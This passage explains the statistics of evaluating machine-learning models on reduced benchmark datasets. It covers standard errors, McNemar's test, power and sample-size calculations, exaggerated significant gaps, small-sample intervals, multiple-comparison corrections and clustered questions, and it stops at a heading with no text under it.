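# Downsampling benchmark datasets and the number of examples needed to compare models

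## Why the size of a benchmark dataset matters

A benchmark dataset is a collection of questions or tasks with known correct answers, which researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Downsampling one means keeping only part of it, chosen at random or by some rule. People do this to save money and computing time, but it makes comparisons less precise. The fewer examples a benchmark contains, the further apart two models have to be before researchers can distinguish the difference from luck. The number of examples needed can be calculated, but it depends on how close the models are and on what one wants to conclude about them.

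In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, a benchmark traditionally has three portions. A model learns the task from the training set, and its developers use the validation set to choose between versions and settings. They keep the test set out of both steps so that its score measures performance on examples the model has not seen. GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks from 2018, follows this pattern. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) lists GLUE test sets ranging from 147 to 390,965 examples.

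Benchmarks for large language models follow the pattern less closely, because the models are already trained on general text and often need no further training for a particular task. Cameron Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the questions are divided in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Five questions per subject are worked examples to show the model, about 1,500 more form a validation set, and the rest are the test set, with at least 100 questions in each subject. Benchmarks for agents (models that work through many steps with tools, such as to repair software) are much smaller. The eight that Ndzomga (2026) studied in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* contain 45 to 307 tasks each.

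### Accuracy as an estimate

The usual score is accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right. People rarely care about the particular questions in a test set, however. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating them as a random draw from a far larger, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance, due to the draw alone, between the score and the model's true accuracy over the whole super-population.

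Its formula takes only a few lines. Give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's true accuracy. A single answer then lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, and the standard error is the square root of that:

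standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since nobody knows p, evaluators put the observed score in its place. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives the customary 95% confidence interval. For a model that scores 80%:

| Test examples | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 79.2% to 80.8% |

The error in a benchmark score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times the data gives ten times the precision. Removing three quarters of the examples only doubles the error, which may encourage anyone thinking of cutting a test set. But small differences are hard to detect, because halving the error takes four times as many examples.

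The top row of the table may be unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the approximation behind such intervals works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but estimates uncertainty poorly for those with fewer than a few hundred. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, which is not true when, say, ten questions are about the same passage of text.

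### Telling two models apart

A single score is seldom useful by itself. Suppose, following a worked case from Card and colleagues, that a test set has 500 examples and that a new model is truly 2 points more accurate than an old one. Suppose also that only the new model is right on 6% of examples, and only the old model on 4%. In a typical draw, the new model alone is right on 30 examples and the old model alone on 20, which gives the new model a lead of 10. The other 450 examples, which both models get right or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. It therefore helps to give both models the same questions and compare them example by example. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to a medical study that measures the same patients before and after treatment.

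A significance test can show whether a lead of 10 is convincing. It starts from the null hypothesis that the models are equally accurate. Each of the 50 disagreements is then a fair coin toss, and one model will usually lead by chance. Researchers therefore fix a significance level in advance, commonly 5%, as the risk they will accept of declaring a difference where there is none. Fair coin tosses produce a lead of 14 or more, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time, which is too often, and a lead of 16 or more about 3% of the time. A lead of 10 is therefore not significant, and the new model would need a lead of at least 16 examples, or 3.2 points.

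A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when the models are equal. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to find a gap that exists. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when there is a real gap of a given size. To estimate it, Card and colleagues simulated many test sets from the assumed 6% and 4%, ran the significance test on each, and counted the significant results. With 500 examples the power was about 25%, so about three out of four such experiments would miss a real 2-point improvement. With 2,000 examples the power was close to 80%, the usual minimum.

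The same calculation can also give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a given test set would reveal with 80% power. In the example, it is about 4 points for 500 examples and about 2 points for 2,000. As a rule of thumb, it equals 2.8 standard errors of the gap, the sum of 1.96 for statistical significance and 0.84 for 80% power. Miller recommends calculating it before an evaluation to decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

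A non-significant result on 500 examples is no evidence that the models are equal, since a test with 25% power usually misses a real difference. A significant result doesn't show that the difference is important, either. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) point out in *NLPStatTest* that two real systems almost never have exactly the same accuracy. Even a trivial difference therefore becomes significant on a large enough dataset.

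### Exaggerated and reversed gaps

Small test sets miss real improvements and also inflate the ones they detect. In the example above, the true lead is 10 examples and significance requires 16. Every significant result in the new model's favour must therefore overstate its advantage by at least 60%, while experiments that measure the lead about correctly don't reach significance. Card and colleagues put the average overstatement at a factor of 1.9, so a 2-point improvement is typically reported as about 4 points. With 2,000 examples, the factor drops to 1.1.

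*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result with the wrong sign, where the worse model comes out ahead. At 80% power, significant results exaggerate the true difference by a factor of only 1.12 on average and practically never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

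Power can easily be that low when models are close. With the same 500 examples and 10% disagreement but a true gap of half a point, only about one experiment in twenty gives a significant result. Roughly 15% of those significant results favour the wrong model, and a lead of 16 examples overstates the true gap by a factor of more than six.

Even a large dataset can give misleading results if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, which is large by the standards of psychology. The most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and everyone else 48%, a statistically significant difference. But earlier research on sex ratios makes a true difference of even 1 percentage point implausible. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large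 on average.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, argues that these concepts are useful for teaching but recommends other tools for designing and reading studies. Researchers can test against the smallest difference that would matter, instead of against zero, or report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. In the running example, the critical effect size is the lead of 16, so a reader can see that a significant result would exaggerate any smaller true lead. The disagreement is about what to report, not about the underlying arithmetic.

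Leaderboards inflate the top score even when nobody runs a significance test, because the model in first place probably owes its position partly to a lucky draw of questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of 173 models ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. They estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

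### Two things a score can estimate

So far, the target has been accuracy on all the examples a test set represents. Sometimes people want only the score on the dataset itself. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first "generalized accuracy" and the second "benchmark accuracy".

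Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and enough repeated runs will measure it precisely. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain because of the choice of questions, and repeated runs don't remove that uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes this for some pairs of models on a set of hard science questions.

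Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, concludes that if a fixed set of questions isn't treated as a sample from a wider population, the gap between two models on it is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test. In one of Kotawala's examples, the language models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. No test is needed to say that they differed on those questions. The evidence that they differ on questions of this type in general is borderline, because one standard test puts the result just inside the 5% level and another puts it just outside.

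For most purposes, generalized accuracy is what matters, since people choose models for work that is not in the benchmark. But studies of downsampling often judge a reduced test set by whether it reproduces the scores or ranking from the full set, which treats the full set's results as correct. Even a subset that matches those results exactly can reproduce errors that arise from which examples happened to be included in the full set.

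### Why people cut datasets, and what they cut

The most obvious motive for using a smaller benchmark is computing cost. Evaluating 30 models on HELM, a broad language-model benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022, took roughly $100,000 of computing, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Agents are also expensive to evaluate, because each task can involve a long series of model calls. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Running everything eight times, to see how much the results vary, would cost around $320,000. Developers also test repeatedly as they work, and according to *EarlyEval* (2026), many practitioners cannot afford frequent evaluation when it takes dozens of passes at several hundred dollars each.

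Human labour is the other large expense. People have to write and check the answers, and for open-ended output such as summaries they often have to judge every response. In a sample of 2019 conference papers that used human ratings, Card and colleagues found that 69% of the experiments covered 100 items or fewer. Using fewer items saves labour but makes real differences between models harder to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes that inconclusive human evaluations frequently reflect too little statistical power rather than models of equal quality.

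A benchmark's size also affects who can run it. Ndzomga describes the cost of agent benchmarks as a barrier for independent researchers and small labs. If only the companies that build the models can afford to test them properly, outsiders cannot check the results. A smaller benchmark that a university group can run therefore has an advantage over a better one that is too expensive.

"Cutting the dataset" can mean quite different things, however, with different consequences.

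Removing test examples at random doesn't change a model's expected score, but it makes the measured score noisier by increasing its standard error. SWE-bench Verified has a "Mini" version with 50 of its 500 tasks. For a model with 80% accuracy, this reduction raises the standard error from 1.8 to about 5.7 percentage points.

Cutting training examples changes the models being compared. A model trained on a tenth of the data is usually weaker, though the test set measures its performance about as precisely as before. The method that does best with little data may not do best with a lot, so a comparison on the smaller training set can be misleading.

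Dropping whole tasks changes what a benchmark measures. If a suite loses its only translation task, adding examples to the remaining tasks will not show how well a model translates. The loss may be tolerable when tasks overlap, and Ndzomga cites work in which small subsets of datasets preserved the model rankings of much larger suites.

Equalising means cutting a benchmark's training or test sets to the size of the smallest, so that every task or language has the same number of examples. Reducing every GLUE test set to the 147 examples of the smallest would discard more than 99.9% of the largest. For a model with 80% accuracy on that largest task, the standard error would rise from 0.06 to 3.3 percentage points.

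## Calculating how many examples a comparison needs

The number of examples needed to compare two models on the same right-or-wrong questions depends on the true gap in their accuracy, Δ, and their disagreement rate, d, which is the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. A short formula gives this number from Δ and d. Choosing values for them is harder, because neither is known before the evaluation.

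### McNemar's test

Any pair of models sorts a test set into four groups. Take the earlier case of 500 examples with a 2-point gap, and suppose the models' accuracies are 64% and 66%. A typical draw looks like this:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 300 | 30 |
| **New model wrong** | 20 | 150 |

The new model gets 330 examples right and the old model 320. As before, the lead of 10 comes entirely from the 50 disagreements, because on every other example the models are both right or both wrong. If 100 of the hardest questions, which both models get wrong, became easy enough for both to get right, both accuracies would rise by 20 points and the lead would still be 10 examples.

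The standard significance test for such data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of examples that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement moves the lead up or down by 1 with equal probability. A step of that kind has a variance of 1, so the lead after b + c steps has a variance of b + c. McNemar's test divides the squared lead by this variance:

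χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

A value above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level. Here the value is 10²/50 = 2, which is well below that threshold.

The test has several versions, which can give different results in close cases. The formula above approximates the coin tosses with a smooth curve, which makes a lead of 14 significant. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and requires the lead of 16 given earlier. A compromise, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed result. This lowers the p-value for a lead of 14 from 6.5% to 4.9%, so 14 is enough again. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements and a corrected form of the smooth approximation for 25 or more. Researchers should pick a version before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours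 them.

### The sample-size formula

To plan a test set, give each example a score of +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the gap. A share d of the scores are +1 or −1, whose square is 1, and the rest are 0, so the average squared score is d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or d − Δ². With n independent examples,

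standard error of the gap = √((d − Δ²)/n).

An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. Power therefore reaches 80% when Δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − Δ²)/Δ².

Both d and Δ are fractions, so a 2-point gap is 0.02. The squared bracket is about 7.85. With 10% disagreement and a 2-point gap, n is 7.85 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 1,950 examples.

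| True gap (points) | n if d = 5% | n if d = 10% | n if d = 20% | n per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 310 | 620 | 680 |
| 2 | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 4,700 |
| 1 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 | 19,500 |
| 0.5 | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 | 79,000 |

(The unpaired column assumes that the old model has 85% accuracy.)

Halving the gap Δ about quadruples the number of examples needed. Unless the gap is large, the Δ² in the numerator is tiny, so n is close to 7.85 × d/Δ², and halving Δ divides Δ² by four. Doubling the disagreement rate d only doubles n.

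The formula can also give the smallest gap that an existing test set can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items and uses a stricter significance level of 1%, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Its smallest detectable gap is about 3.42 × √(d/n). The top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, which makes the detectable gap 3.6 points. The largest actual gap among them is 2.8 points, which is too small for this test set to detect reliably.

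Those systems could hardly show a detectable gap. Two models can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of examples on which they disagree, and 3.6% of 322 items is about 12, so one system would have to be right and the other wrong on all 12. A single language has only about 26 items, and even with 25% disagreement the detectable gap is 34 points, so *PolyRoute* gives no rankings for individual languages.

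### What pairing saves

Sometimes researchers can't match the two models' answers. The models may have answered different questions, or their developers may have published only total scores. The variance of the gap is then the sum of the variances of the two accuracies, and the number of examples for each model becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/Δ²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies. This is what the paired formula would give for two models whose mistakes had nothing to do with each other. Two unrelated models with about 85% accuracy would disagree on about 25% of examples. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they disagree less, and a paired comparison benefits from that. If they disagree on 10%, pairing cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 2.5 for small gaps.

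The saving from pairing can be larger. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with 8,862 examples, Card and colleagues estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.18 points without pairing and 0.56 points with it. An unpaired comparison would need more than four times as many examples to detect a 0.56-point effect.

Publishing each model's answer to each question therefore has much the same effect as enlarging the benchmark, and it takes almost no extra work. Planners should also check which formula their software uses. The quick power calculation in Chandrahas's library uses the unpaired formula, so it gives a larger number of examples than a paired comparison needs. The library also has a slower simulation option that accounts for questions that are hard for both models.

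### Estimating power by simulation

Card and colleagues recommend a more general method, which is to simulate the whole experiment many times. For two models and McNemar's test, it has five steps:

1. Choose the significance test and level in advance.
2. Turn the assumptions into probabilities. If the models agree on 90% of examples and the gap is 2 points, only the new model is right on (10 + 2)/2 = 6% of examples, and only the old model on (10 − 2)/2 = 4%.
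3. Choose a test-set size and draw that many imaginary examples with these probabilities.
4. Run the significance test on the imaginary test set, and record the p-value, the size of the lead and which model is ahead.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the truly better model wins by a significant margin.

The same runs give the exaggeration factor, which is the average size of the significant gaps divided by the true gap. This procedure produced the earlier figures for this case, which were about 25% power and an exaggeration factor of 1.9 with 500 examples, and nearly 80% power with 2,000. The formula gives slightly higher power, 29% and 81%, probably because it uses a smooth curve, which makes significance a little easier to reach than in a test that works with whole numbers of examples.

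Card and colleagues also say that 500 examples would be enough for a 4-point gap, or for a 2-point gap between models that agree on 97.5% of examples. The formula gives about 480 examples in both cases, because doubling the gap and dividing the disagreement rate by four have the same effect on d/Δ².

Simulation takes only minutes on a laptop and, unlike the formula, also works for scores that aren't simple averages. BLEU, for example, compares a machine translation system's output with reference translations and gives one score for the whole test set. To test a difference in BLEU, researchers repeatedly swap the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the original one. Card and colleagues measured how much each swap changed the difference in four comparisons of English–German systems. Some swaps had no effect,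 and the effects of the rest followed a sharply peaked curve. They simulated comparisons from this pattern and found that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

For F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, a simulation needs more assumptions. The researcher has to specify how common each class is and how often the models agree and disagree within each class.

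### Choosing values for d and Δ

The best source for estimating the gap between two models and their rate of agreement is a validation set that both have already answered. Card and colleagues compared pairs of models from 144 submitted to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard and found that both quantities closely matched those on the test set, with correlations of 0.99. They then used the validation results to predict which submissions would beat the previous best. Of 143 submissions, 19 had improved enough on the validation set to give a significance test at least 80% power, and 14 of those (74%) were significantly better on the test set. Only 3 of the other 124 were. The approach is less reliable if developers have tuned one of the models heavily on the validation set, because part of its lead there will disappear on new data.

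If the old model's answers aren't available, past results can give a rough idea. Card and colleagues took the test-set predictions of ten strong models on the GLUE tasks and fitted a regression to 270 pairwise comparisons:

agreement = 0.4142 + 0.5819 × lower accuracy − 0.4662 × gap.

All the quantities are fractions, and the disagreement rate d is 1 minus the agreement. If the weaker model has 90% accuracy and the gap is 2 points, the predicted agreement is 0.4142 + 0.5237 − 0.0093 = 0.929. The disagreement rate is then about 7%, and the sample-size formula gives roughly 1,400 examples. If the weaker model has 80% accuracy, the disagreement rate is 13% and the comparison needs about 2,500 examples, because less accurate models make more mistakes and so can disagree more often.

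The regression explains 97% of the variation in agreement among those models, but all of them were strong systems from 2018 to 2020, tested on a handful of English tasks. A similar regression for SQuAD 2.0 has different coefficients and predicts about 6% disagreement for the case with 90% accuracy, which lowers the requirement to around 1,100 examples. There is little reason to trust either equation for a benchmark of software-repair tasks that most models fail.

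Past results can also suggest how big a gap to expect. Card and colleagues estimated from 14 papers on GLUE that each extra point of accuracy in the previous best model reduces the typical improvement by about 0.26 points. This prediction is much less precise, as the regression explains 69% of the variation.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to audit published claims about compressed models, which are versions of existing models that are cheaper to run. It often does this without access to the models' individual answers. It takes the disagreement rate from a catalogue of measured rates, using the entry closest in compression method, degree of compression and benchmark. It then checks how much the result changes if the two models' errors are assumed to be unrelated.

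Even with no relevant data, d can't be smaller than the gap and is unlikely to be larger than it would be for two unrelated models. For accuracies of 85% and 87%, those limits are 2% and about 24%. In 1992, the statistician Peter Lachenbruch proposed planning with a value in the middle, which here is 13% and gives about 2,550 examples. Card and colleagues found that this default usually led to detectable gaps similar to those from their regression, though on SQuAD 2.0 the default gave 0.91 points and the regression gave 0.56.

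A wrong guess about the gap matters more than a wrong guess about disagreement. If a team collects 1,950 examples because it expects a 2-point improvement, but the true improvement is 1.5 points, the power is about 56% instead of 80%. Card and colleagues recommend computing the power for a range of plausible values instead of relying on one. It is also sensible to set Δ to the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as which model to deploy. This doesn't require predicting the true gap, and if the comparison then detects no difference, the team has probably not missed one large enough to affect its decision.

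### Calculating power after the experiment

Some researchers calculate power after the evaluation, treating the gap they observed as the true one. Card and colleagues advise against this because the resulting "observed power" only restates the p-value. If the observed gap is z standard errors, the observed power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below z − 1.96. A result exactly on the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%. Any non-significant result has less, so reporting its low observed power adds no information. The draw with 30 and 20 disagreements, for example, has an observed power of 29%.

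After a significant result, the calculation instead overstates power, because it starts from an exaggerated gap. In the 500-example case, entering the smallest significant lead, 16, into the formula gives a power of about 62%, but the true power is about 25%.

Zhu and colleagues' toolkit includes two forms of retrospective power analysis. In one, the user supplies an expected difference from previous studies, which avoids the problem. In the other, the software resamples the observed scores, so any chance error in those scores carries over into the result. Reusing the observed disagreement rate is less of a concern, provided the gap isn't also taken from the observed scores. The calculation for the *PolyRoute* leaders works this way, using the measured disagreement rate to find what gap would be detectable.

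The test-set size also has to stay fixed once the evaluation starts, unless the statistical test has a stopping rule designed for adding examples. Card and colleagues point out that a researcher who keeps adding examples until the result is significant will eventually find a significant difference even between identical models.

People often use post-hoc power because they want to claim that two models are equally good. An equivalence test addresses that claim directly. The researcher chooses a margin, m, and tests whether the gap is smaller than m in both directions. If the models are truly equal, 80% power requires about 8.6 × d/m² examples. With 10% disagreement and a 2-point margin, that is about 2,150, slightly more than it takes to detect a 2-point gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* labels a claim of unchanged accuracy "underpowered" if its test set was too small to establish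 equivalence within the margin the claim states, or within 2 points if it states none.

### Small test sets and extreme scores

The formulas above depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation fails when scores are close to 0 or 100% or when the test set has fewer than a few hundred examples. Many current benchmarks are that small. FrontierMath has around 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

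In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the usual intervals contain the true accuracy. They picked 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 test sets for each one, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller test sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times to see how much the score varies, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

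The average shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, and the interval implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake. With 100 questions, any score above about 96%, other than a perfect one, gives an interval that extends past 100%.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It includes every possible accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score.

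| Score | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which is calculated by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updating on the observed answers. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Bayesian interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, close to the Wilson interval, so the choice hardly matters. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. They decline to name a test-set size above which the normal approximation is safe, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large test sets.

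Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared a wider range of methods on test sets of 15 to 100 items. The simulations used artificial data, including some deliberately awkward cases, and samples from real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single model, but for pairs prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each model's favour and then applies the usual formula. For the 500-example case, it gives a gap of 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8.

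The evidence for choosing Bonett–Price over the paired Bayesian method is fairly weak. In the artificial data, the intervals from both methods contained the true gap more than 97% of the time on average. In the worst case, the Bonett–Price intervals contained it 91.7% of the time and the Bayesian intervals 89.0%. However, Bonett–Price is much faster, and Arawjo found that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items.

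Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In the artificial paired data, the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true gap 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real benchmark results, the figures were higher, at 83% and 95.5% respectively. The warning therefore matters most for very small test sets and for lopsided results, where nearly all the disagreements favour one model.

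Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for testing significance. In the artificial data, its average power was 33%, compared with 28% for the exact version. Its false-positive rate averaged about 2% but reached 7.7% in the least favourable setting.

Better methods make the error bars more accurate, but they can't make up for missing data. On the exact test, five disagreements that all favour the same model have a p-value of 6.25%, so a comparison needs at least six disagreements to reach significance. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a 50-question test set produces about five disagreements. The mid-p version of the test would count five out of five as significant, but not if even one disagreement favoured the other model. Even the figure of 310 examples in the first row of the sample-size table is slightly too low, so at this scale it is safer to simulate the planned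 test than to rely on the formula.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. All these methods assume that questions are independent, so they need adjusting when questions come in related groups or a question is answered more than once.

### Comparing many models

A leaderboard of nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.8 false positives. The usual remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the comparisons.

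The simplest way to account for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 36 pairs and a significance level of 0.05, each p-value has to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Zhu and colleagues applied this correction to all 120 pairs of 16 translation systems. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold.

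Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published MMLU scores of nine models, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. Although the test set has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Those three gaps had p-values of roughly 2% to 3%, so each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only total scores and therefore had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might well have found significant differences between some of these models.

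The correction raises the number of examples needed, but less than in proportion to the number of comparisons. Detecting a 2-point gap with 10% disagreement takes about 1,950 examples for one comparison and about 4,100 for 36, or 2.1 times as many. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that imitate survey respondents, compares 37 models, or 666 pairs, on 100 respondents. The correction increases its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations of the paired differences. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after the correction would take about 2.9 times as many respondents.

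Large gaps remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. *PolyRoute* tests 78 pairs of systems at an uncorrected 1% level and finds 55 significant differences. With a Bonferroni correction, 48 of them remain significant.

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when all the models answer the same questions, because a set of questions that happens to favor one model affects every comparison that includes it. For 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates the resulting correlation between comparisons by resampling. For smaller test sets, or when a model has fewer than five right or five wrong answers, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which uses the fact that if two models differ, a third can't be equal to both. For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is closely related to Bonferroni.

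These refinements bring only a small gain. In Arawjo's artificial right-or-wrong data, the best model differed significantly from all the others 21.0% of the time with Bonferroni and 22.8% with either Romano–Wolf or Shaffer. The rate was 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg, but that method offers weaker protection because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results rather than the chance of having any.

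Making fewer comparisons helps more than choosing a more sophisticated correction. A team that only wants to know how its new model compares with eight existing ones can plan those 8 tests instead of all 36 possible pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, it then needs about 3,200 examples to detect a 2-point gap, rather than 4,100. The team has to choose its tests before seeing the results, because the correction must cover every comparison it ran, including any it leaves out of the paper.

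## When examples are not independent

The sample sizes in the previous section refer to independent examples, and a dataset can have far fewer of those than rows. Ten questions about one passage take up ten rows, but a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Similar problems arise when researchers generate many questions from one template, translate a question into several languages, or record several answers to it from the same model. If they treat every row as independent, their error bars will be too narrow.

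### Questions that come in groups

DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For data like this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that treats the groups, not the questions, as the independent draws. It adds a term to the ordinary standard error, SE:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

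Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions, i and j, from the same group. A pair adds a positive amount if the model scored above s̄ on both questions or below s̄ on both. If results within a group are unrelated, the positive and negative amounts roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, each group counts as a single observation.

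Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. It equals the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
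| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the translations add much less information than new problems would.

The clustered formula needs actual scores. For planning, there is a shortcut that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the average score:

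design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In this formula, m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that lies between groups. If group sizes vary, the average size is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.3. This value is realistic, since the MGSM ratio implies about 0.28. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 1,000/3.7 = 270 independent questions. Its confidence intervals should be √3.7, or 1.9, times as wide as those from the ordinary formula.

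Writing more questions for the same groups hardly helps. Doubling every group to 20 questions raises the effective sample size from 270 to about 300, and no number of extra questions can take it past 100/0.3, or 333. Writing the same number of new questions for 100 new groups would double the effective sample size to 540. For the same reason, cutting questions from every group reduces the effective sample size less than dropping whole groups. Keeping five questions from every group leaves about 227, while keeping all ten questions from half the groups leaves 135.

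Benchmarks generated from templates can have very large groups of related questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 5,180 questions about faults in industrial equipment, generated from 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 per rule. Confidence intervals based on each model's accuracy per rule were 3.2 times as wide as intervals based on individual questions. The gap between the top two models had a p-value of 0.15 in a test that treated all the questions as independent, and 0.51 in a test that compared the models rule by rule.

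De Silva and colleagues estimate an effective sample size of about 130, based on an intraclass correlation of 0.896, but that is probably too low. With a correlation that high, models would nearly always get all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. Intervals 3.2 times as wide imply an effective sample size of about 500, still less than a tenth of the number of questions.

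Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With fewer, the standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

### Groups in a paired comparison

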